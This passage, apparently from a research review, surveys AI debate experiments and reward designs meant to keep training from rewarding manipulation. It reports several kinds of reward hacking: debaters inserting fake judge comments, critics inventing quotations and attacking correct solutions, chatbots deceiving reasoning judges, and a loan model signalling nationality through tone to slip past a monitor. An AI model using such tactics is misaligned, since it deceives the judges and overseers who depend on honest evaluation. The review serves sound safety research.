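The improvement with debate was statistically significant. In consultancy, judges who believed whatever they heard would have done about as well as the actual judges, because the consultant defended the false statement in half of the sessions. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, in which one system argues for its own answer.

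The study's 507 human judgements are split across five conditions, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. The percentages for debate are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. That group started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), an earlier test with people who held prior beliefs about disputed claims, found smaller gains from debate.

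AI judges were less consistent. The table shows how several did when the researchers hadn't given them any belief to start from.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

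Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and it could still confuse them. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to start from a true or false general belief, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude Sonnet 4, which moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. This is a problem for developers who want to replace human judges with cheaper models, since a small model may judge worse after hearing both sides.

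The study is also the first real test of juries. Combining several people's votes after a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident voters raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in panels of different models, which is roughly what Voudouris's argument about shared errors would lead us to expect, although the researchers had also given those judges different personas.

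### When the biases would cancel

The two studies are compatible. Carro and colleagues compared people before and after an evenly matched debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without an advantage for one side. Judges can learn a good deal from a debate and still be open to rhetoric. If the 8.6-point shift applied to Carro and colleagues' judges, a liar who was the only debater using rhetoric would lower their accuracy from 57.6% to about 49%, which is still higher than before the debate. This is only a rough estimate because the subjects and debaters differed.

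In self-play, though, a tactic that works for one copy of a model is available to the other. Let $t$ be the advantage that the evidence gives the honest debater, and let $r_h$ and $r_l$ be the effects of the honest debater's rhetoric and the liar's. Suppose the chance that the honest debater wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t+r_h-r_l)}}$$

With an invented value of 0.4 for $t$, and 0.35 for the effect of rhetoric, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues' figures imply, the results are:

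| Who uses rhetoric | Chance that the honest debater wins |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| Only the honest debater | 68% |
| Only the liar | 51% |
| Both | 60% |
| Both, and it drowns out three quarters of the evidence | 52% |

The biases cancel in the fourth row, but training would still reinforce the rhetoric, because each debater does better with it whatever the other does. In the last row, the rhetoric gives neither side an advantage, yet the verdict is little better than chance. This could easily happen with verbosity, since a judge reading two padded speeches has less attention left for the evidence. An opponent can change this by exposing a trick so that it hurts the debater who uses it, but only if the judge understands the objection and cares about it.

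Some advantages can't cancel out because only one debater has them. The advantage of speaking first is easy to deal with by holding each debate twice in opposite orders or having both sides write at once. It is harder to deal with a judge who already believes the false answer, or a falsehood that is simpler than the truth, because the honest debater can't copy the advantage these give the liar. Carro and colleagues' results are encouraging here, since debate corrected far more of their human judges than it misled. But their debaters didn't know what the judge believed, and a system trained against the same judges for long enough could learn it.

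## What self-play does to debaters and judges

Irving and colleagues designed debate to be learned through self-play, the method that made computer programs better at Go than any human, but few of the debaters described so far had practised.

The rules of Go decide who has won, whereas a debate is decided by a judge, who can make mistakes. A bizarre move that wins at Go is a good move, because winning is the only goal. A debater that starts winning more often may have become better at finding the truth or better at manipulating the judge, and its score would look the same either way. Just as Go programs found moves that people had missed for centuries, debaters may find arguments that no human has used and no judge has learned to distrust. The hope is that the other debater, which has trained just as hard, will expose them.

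Write $J(a,c)$ for the score that the judge gives an answer $a$ after reading a critique $c$. Self-play between a debater that answers and a critic that attacks the answer pushes towards

$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

so the first debater looks for the answer that best survives attack, and the critic looks for the attack that does most damage. Whether this helps depends on which attacks do most damage. Here are some invented scores:

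| Answer | No critic | Critic points out real flaws | Critic bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Training favours the wrong answer without a critic and the correct answer with an honest one. But the critic's reward is whatever the other debater loses, so against a correct answer it gets 0.8 for bluffing and only 0.25 for being honest. Once the critic bluffs, the judge gives nearly every answer a low score. The correct answer still scores slightly higher, so training weakly favours it. If the bluff worked equally well against both answers, the verdicts would provide no training signal.

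### An early success

Researchers at Anthropic tried training debaters in 2023, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) achieved the first clear gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Copies of a small Llama 3 model debated questions about short stories, each defending an assigned answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted to match people's verdicts on earlier debates, and it could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side.

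In a tournament between versions of the model, the starting version won 31% of its debates and the fully trained one won 67%. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when it judged the trained version, even though training hadn't used the correct answers. A consultant trained to argue unopposed went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge became no more accurate.

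Rebuttals don't seem to explain the difference. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Debates with a single turn, which left no chance for rebuttal, worked as well as debates with two.

What the models learned in training may matter more. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as the starting version. The consultant seems to have quoted less, and nearly all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned what worked on one judge. A trick probably works less well when the judge can compare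 it with a well-supported speech for the other side.

The experiment's conditions favoured debate, because the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. The experiment measured the judge's accuracy, but a developer who stops running debates after training needs the model's own answers to improve. The experiment didn't test for that, because the model was assigned a side in each debate and never chose an answer itself.

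### Critics that learned to bluff

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Wells et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which the model chose its own answers. One copy solved a competition maths problem, another criticised the solution, and a much weaker model judged whether it was right. Over training, solutions to unseen problems improved, and they ended up better than those from training without a critic but worse than those from training with an answer key.

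Meanwhile, in the version with the longest debates, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it had started to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate, in harsh and emotional language. When it had two turns, it learned to agree in the first that the solution looked right, then condemn it in the second, when the other side could no longer reply. A stronger judge also became less accurate, but more slowly.

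This resembles the last column of the invented table, where the judge rejects most correct answers but a correct answer still earns a slightly higher reward than a wrong one. The rules made this likely because the critic spoke last and was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, which gave it no reason to admit that one was sound. Possible repairs include penalising the critic when the other debater shows that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time, though either change might lead to a subtler trick.

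The evidence is preliminary. The main results come from one training run per method, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison. The model could already solve most of the problems, so they held it back by limiting how much it could write.

Critics don't necessarily behave this way before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in the three model pairings where untrained critics helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that rewarding critics for winning taught them to attack correct answers more effectively.

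### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger test in August 2026, with harder maths problems that left the model plenty of room to improve. Alice, the first debater, solves a problem. Bob then argues that her solution is wrong, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. Alice and Bob are the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with different instructions. Both can reason privately before they write.

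The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

The judge votes eight times on each debate. If a fraction $r$ of the votes goes to Alice, she earns $r$ and Bob earns $1-r$. Six votes for Alice would give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. The researchers kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only for measurement.

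Alice first trained without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to write authoritatively and to include passages that posed as comments from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

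With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took mathematical shortcuts. The judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The researchers compared the peaks with what the model achieved when an answer key set the reward:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
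| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key shows roughly how much better a perfect judge would have done. Debate closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

That is 45% of a small gap, about 2 percentage points. The researchers put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure comes from a single training run, which makes the 45% even less certain.

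The stable accuracy matters more in practice. When Alice trained alone, someone with an answer key could have stopped training when accuracy peaked, but developers need an AI judge for questions where they have no answer key. They would see the reward rising and keep training while the answers got worse. With debate, it mattered much less when training stopped, but training was slower, partly because half of it was for Bob.

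### Why Bob needed a word limit

Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's finished solution and can tailor his attack to it, while she has to write a solution that will survive any attack he might make. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Accuracy then collapsed. If $r$ is close to zero for right and wrong answers alike, Alice can no longer learn from the reward which answers are better.

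The researchers therefore told Bob to use no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. This kept the contest even. They think training on debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint, though, since 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake to a judge who knows less mathematics than either debater.

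The limit didn't make Bob honest. His usual instructions were to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. Some of his criticisms pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. He behaved the same way when he was simply told to make the strongest case against Alice. This is good evidence for premise 3, because the reward reinforced a way of influencing the judge that his usual instructions had forbidden.

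The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she obeyed at first, once writing in her solution that she was supposed to get it wrong. She then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without Bob. The researchers describe this as a fairly mild test, and a model that had learned a harmful aim of its own might be much harder to correct.

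They also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied on bluffing, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy nearly to what it had been under the normal judge without a reply, although her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals changed almost nothing in the earlier tests with untrained debaters, but they may matter more once training has taught critics to make things up.

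A further test suggests that the judge was the main obstacle. The researchers froze Alice and used the answer key to reward Bob for telling right solutions from wrong ones. He learned to do this reasonably well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

Tricks that fool the judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key did much better on familiar problems than on unseen ones. The gap in reward was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge is much the same on every question, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a fairly small number of questions where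 the judge is easy to fool could do a lot of damage.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the same team argues that Bob's lies don't matter much in themselves, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer. Bob's role is to put her under pressure, like a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But the team regards his hacking of the judge as a serious limitation, because a judge distracted by bluster may miss a real flaw.

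Another concern is that Alice and Bob are the same model, so about half of the training goes into making the model that developers will release better at attacking solutions, including correct ones. The model is instructed which role to play, and it may well keep the two apart. But the experiment measured only mathematics, so it can't show whether users would encounter any of Bob's habits. This is worth checking because Jose and Stastny found that a model which learned to cheat on coding problems also behaved worse elsewhere. Developers could instead train two separate models, which would take twice the memory.

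### Whether the critic has to train too

Self-play is slow and hard to keep stable, so it would help to know whether an ordinary, untrained critic is good enough. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using best-of-n selection, which imitates training with less compute by keeping the highest-scoring of many drafts.

For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acting as judge scored each pair. The researchers could then imitate a better-trained solver by favouring high-scoring solutions, or a better-trained critic by favouring the most damaging critiques. On coding problems with no critic, favouring high-scoring solutions more strongly raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic largely corrected this. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear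 difference. A round of rebuttals improved accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

If this were true of real training, any critic would provide most of the benefit of debate. But in preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than no critic, and sometimes worse.

The two results may be compatible. Selection can only find tricks that a model already sometimes produces, and it starts over with each question. Training can develop a trick over thousands of questions, and a critic that never changes gives it a fixed target. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that, with only 28 questions, it could have missed a modest benefit from better critics. The DeepMind result is more informative about training, although it is reported in only one sentence of a long paper.

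### A game that never got going

In UK AISI's safety case, debate training produces an honest model because honesty is the best strategy for both debaters when each plays as well as possible. The argument therefore also depends on training bringing real models close to optimal play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to do this with prover-estimator debate, which is designed to stop a debater from hiding a mistake in an argument too long for anyone to search.

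They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts, and a stronger model checked the claim at the end of each debate. For every smaller claim that the prover put forward, the estimator paid a penalty of

$$(y - p)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the estimator gave the claim, and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The estimator therefore did best by giving accurate probabilities. The prover earned more for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

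Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed during training. In one debate between the larger, 3-billion-parameter models, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%. These results look much more like a failure to learn than like the exploitation of the estimator's weaknesses described in the abstract.

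Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the method, but they argue that the problem is structural and not just due to small models. Their experiment can't support that claim. The debates were short, the models often couldn't break down a claim sensibly, and training the largest one for 120 rounds took four days. The fair conclusion is that a proof about ideal players doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce them. It remains an open question whether stronger models would learn to play the game properly or to cheat at it.

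### A model that judges itself

Researchers also call it "self-play" when a model writes answers, judges them itself and trains on its own verdicts. This setup has no opponent, so it gives some idea of what the critic contributes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested it on school maths problems with a small Qwen 3 model. Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low, and compared its verdicts with an answer key the model never saw.

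Training raised the share of answers that the model passed from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. The resulting gap of about 0.74 was close to the 0.80 that a judge would produce by passing every answer. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it got most problems right and the gap was only about 0.1. The danger is therefore greatest when a model is often wrong and most needs correcting.

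Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers, although the model had never trained against them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| A larger Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| The first three, all of which must agree | 44% | 55% |

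Requiring the three judges to agree helped, but not enough, because they shared too many weaknesses. When Zhou used their unanimous verdict as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three at once, and they accepted 73% of its wrong answers.

The judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own, so it went wrong because it had seen the proposed answer first. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before deciding, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so one that is right 93% of the time should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers.

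Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and across three training runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model didn't become more accurate, but it stopped being rewarded for persuasive mistakes.

This remedy works well, but only for a limited class of problems. It needs a judge that can do the task, whereas debate is meant for cases where the judge couldn't have found the answer alone. In a follow-up on coding, a judge too weak to solve most of the problems did slightly worse when it had to answer first. The remedy also needs answers that a computer can compare automatically, which rules out essays and advice.

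### Stronger judges

A more obvious remedy is a better judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that score answers immediately with judges that reason first. They trained both kinds to imitate a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train small chatbots on general requests. They kept the large model out of the chatbots' training and used it as the standard of quality.

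The chatbots soon learned to exploit the judges that didn't reason. Those judges eventually gave them the maximum score, while the large model's scores for them fell. Larger judges of this kind only delayed the problem. With judges that reasoned, the large model's scores rose too, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters had learned to deceive the judge instead of writing good answers.

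The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public benchmark, where the small Llama beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions to warn it about the pattern, but the deception still worked. The chatbots' scores from the large model began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so a shorter trial would probably have missed the problem.

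This is also a warning for debate research. The DeepMind team suggests that a more powerful model kept out of training could serve as the ground truth on tasks with no answer key. The large model had that role here, and it was fooled. But this training included no opponent, and a critic might well have pointed out what people noticed as soon as they read the outputs.

### From AI judges to human ones

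All of these training experiments used AI judges. Nearly all used tasks with answers that a computer could check, because otherwise the researchers couldn't have told when a judge was wrong.

A critic that gains only from rejection has a reason to argue for it whether the judge is a model or a person, and having the last word helps with human judges too. People also share some of the model judges' weaknesses. The human raters described earlier missed more errors in confident answers, and human judges of debates seemed to favour the side that argued at greater length.

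Other tricks should work much less well on people, who are unlikely to mistake a passage in Alice's solution for their own verdict. People also learn from seeing a trick repeated, while a frozen judge doesn't, even if the trick appears in almost every solution. A made-up quotation is more dangerous, because a judge can catch it only by looking it up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, in the pairings where debate didn't help, AI judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. A tired person could easily do the same.

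People are also too slow to judge most of the debates. Each training step in the experiment by Wells and colleagues used 512 debates, so 100 steps needed about 51,000 verdicts. At five minutes each, that is over 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person working full time. Developers would probably have to train an AI judge to imitate a smaller number of human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did. The debaters could then exploit any mistakes the judge had copied from people, as well as mistakes it made that no person would.

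The DeepMind team expects people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while AI decides the verdicts. An auditor would quickly notice Bob's capital letters. In mathematics, the auditor can also use an answer key to check whether the judge is still reliable. For a research plan or a piece of advice, the auditor has to decide whether the winning argument was good, and may be persuaded by it for the same reasons the judge was.

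## Removing the reward for influencing people

A persuasive system may convince the auditor as well as the judge. Some researchers have therefore tried to change what training optimises so that it doesn't reward influencing people. This could work even when nobody can recognise the manipulation. But a lot of useful work also changes people's minds, and training still has to reward that work.

### Rewarding one step at a time

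Myopic training credits each action only with its immediate reward. Besides discouraging slow schemes, this removes the incentive for useful steps that pay off later, such as asking a clarifying question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the protection without losing the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who can be a person or a model, forecasts how useful each step will turn out to be, and this forecast is added to the step's reward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $A_t$ is the overseer's forecast, training tries to maximise

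$$\text{Ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

The MONA score excludes later rewards, so a reply that gave up some immediate reward to hook the user would score best only if the overseer thought hooking the user was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, using invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant earned more than they spent predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average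 at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh teacher earned $355 a year more than she spent, and the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, the summary stressed how little she had left over. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing applicants' nationality did not affect its decisions.

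Both models received the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the summary with the reward for the later decision. A slanted summary receives no reward of its own, so MONA did not reinforce it.

MONA can't remove the reward for flattery when a flattering reply earns its high rating in the same step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve sycophancy and that the system can still gain by misleading the overseer about how well a step will turn out. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes rewarding a single reply at a time as a widely adopted form of RLHF, so much chatbot training is already myopic. MONA would help more with a companion app that builds up a user's dependence over many conversations.

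The protection depends on the overseer judging each step without seeing its results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of a frozen model's decision on each loan, based on the summary. The slanted summaries came back, because they influenced the frozen model's decisions too. The steps also have to be small enough to judge, since a single step as large as a 50-page report leaves plenty of room for manipulation.

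An overseer can't approve a good plan that they don't understand. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems and would rather see better monitoring first. Chatbots may currently lose fairly little from being trained with a short horizon. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, training over whole conversations consistently matched or beat training on single replies, but only when the simulated users were sufficiently human-like.

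*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses the simplest of the original experiments, in which a program pushes boxes around a small grid, to test learned approval. There seems to be no published test of MONA on a language model newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Leaving beliefs out of the score

A more selective approach keeps the long horizon and removes only the reward a system earns by changing particular things about a person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls these things "delicate". Political beliefs are an example, because it is hard to say which beliefs a system should reward and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them.

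Let $a$ be the action that the system is considering and $\bar{a}$ a harmless default, such as a neutral reply. $Z_a$ is what the person would believe after $a$, and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is what they would believe after the default. $U$ is the total reward. The two objectives are then

$$\text{Ordinary: } U(a, Z_a) \qquad\qquad \text{Path-specific: } U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

The path-specific score measures how much reward the action would earn if it had all its usual effects except its effect on the person's beliefs. This is equivalent to deleting the arrows from the action to the beliefs in a causal diagram, which removes the control incentive.

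For the airline chatbot that sells travel insurance, we can treat the customer's fear of flying as delicate. The sale probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | Ordinary score | Score with fear held at its default level |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the policy covers cancelled flights | 30% | 30% |
| Describes a plane crash, then quotes the price | 50% | 20% |

Ordinary training favours the crash story, but the path-specific score favours the explanation, because the crash story gives a customer little reason to buy if it doesn't make them more afraid.

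The system may still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long route is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary program pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific program scores every option as though the person were still blocking the short route, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route.

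Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news service, treating users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But they still drifted, as they did even when a recommender chose articles at random. The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but the system can still change them as a side effect, so the method is safe only if those side effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this assumption "stability" and say it is hard to prove.

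Applying the method to a chatbot would be harder. Explaining the insurance policy also works by changing what the customer thinks it covers. If the developer held all the customer's beliefs fixed, the explanation would earn no more reward than saying nothing. In RLHF, even honest work earns its rating by changing what the rater believes, so removing that path would leave almost nothing to train on. Developers would have to choose which beliefs to treat as delicate, a choice that Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

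They would also need to know what the person would have believed after a different reply. They can't observe the same person in both situations, so beyond a single step they have to get the score from a simulation or from further assumptions. No test of path-specific objectives on a language model appears to have been published.

### Penalising changes in what people want

Developers can instead let the system influence people but charge it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out how to do this for a recommender. Since some change is normal, they first had to estimate how users' preferences would have changed naturally. They took "naturally" to mean under a recommender that picks items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. The estimate has four steps:

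1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences from their history, so that the inferred preferences predict their next choice.
3. Show a simulated user random items, let the model predict what they choose, and add that choice to their history.
4. Repeat this for many steps and many users, and average the results.

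Training then scores each item that a user chooses in three ways. If $u_t$ is the user's current preferences, $u_0$ their preferences at the start and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ the preferences they would have developed naturally, the reward is

$$r(u_t) + r(u_0) + r(u_t^{\text{nat}})$$

If a recommender turns a keen gardener into a gambler, a poker video will then score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

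Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who became easier to please if their preferences moved in a certain direction. The table compares two recommenders trained to maximise reward over a long horizon.

| Value of what users chose, judged by | No penalty | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Their current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
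| All three added together | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The rise in the total isn't surprising, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The first row, which is the closest measure here to engagement, is more informative, and it fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but few companies would consider a drop of that size slight.

These figures come from a version in which the researchers had access to the users' true preferences. When they trained the recommender on the learned model of users instead, the total was nearly as high, at 15.52. The learned model made the unpenalised recommender look less harmful than it was, estimating its score by users' starting preferences at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. However, it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

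Behaviour alone can't reveal how preferences turn into choices, as Gorman and Armstrong pointed out, so the researchers had to assume a rule. The penalty also applies to good changes. A listener who discovers jazz through an excellent recommender has moved away from both their starting preferences and their natural ones.

A chatbot's developer would have to estimate changes in belief from conversations, and current models are not very good at this. *The Hidden Puppet Master* measured how far people's beliefs moved in 1,035 conversations with language models and asked leading models to predict the shifts. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was about 0.3 to 0.5, so the predictions accounted for roughly 9 to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A chatbot penalised for predicted changes in belief could learn to cause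 the changes that the predictor misses. As with path-specific objectives, no test of this approach on a language model seems to have been published.

### Asking after the consequences are known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting ratings after people see how a decision turned out. Customers who learn that their new phone lacks 5G, for example, will probably change their opinion of the chatbot that sold it to them. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the method simulates them. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a separate model simulates the outcome, and the user sees that outcome before rating the conversation.

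The simulated result must not depend on what the chatbot said, so the researchers keep the conversation out of the simulating model's instructions. Then, even if the simulation is wrong about phones, it doesn't reward the chatbot for lying about them.

The researchers trained small Llama models to give advice on simulated shopping, restaurant and course choices, while a larger Llama model simulated both the users and the outcomes. Ordinary RLHF raised users' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their decisions. Training on hindsight ratings, which users gave after seeing the simulated outcomes, raised both satisfaction and real value.

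They then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Buying a product without the required feature was worth −1, buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

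| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

These chatbots could not be told apart by ratings given straight after the chat, yet one of them left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is the best evidence for any method in this group because it comes from real people and a language model. But the models are small and old, the replies were written in advance, and the purchases were imaginary. Any benefit outside shopping was modest. On a public test of sycophancy where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after ordinary RLHF and 0.667 after hindsight training.

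In the study, people who bought nothing didn't find out what they had missed. Ratings collected this way would not expose a chatbot that talked customers out of a good purchase, much as the booking assistant talked users out of their trips. Hindsight is also least available for the decisions where people may need it most. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone who takes a chatbot's advice to leave their husband may not know for years whether the advice was good, and a simulation is unlikely to predict that reliably.

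Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight ratings because the overseer sees outcomes, which was enough to bring back the slanted summaries in the loan test. They would rather collect forecasts and deal with flattery in some other way. Both teams have a point. A lie about a phone's features is a single step, and the outcome exposes it. But a longer scheme may work by making the outcome itself look good, and showing the rater that outcome makes them more likely to reward the scheme. It will be hard to find one reward that deals with both problems.

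### Whose judgement should count

Relying on hindsight also means assuming that the person looking back is a good judge of what happened to them. A chatbot might change a user in a way that would have horrified them beforehand but that they are glad of afterwards. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem affects every method that optimises for what people want.

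Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Their model has one for each state of mind. Write $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects how they judge things, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action $a$ can change both the state of the world, from $s$ to $s'$, and the person's $\theta$. The same event is then worth $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, which depends on who is judging it. To train a system, the developer has to choose which $\theta$ to use at each step of

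$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

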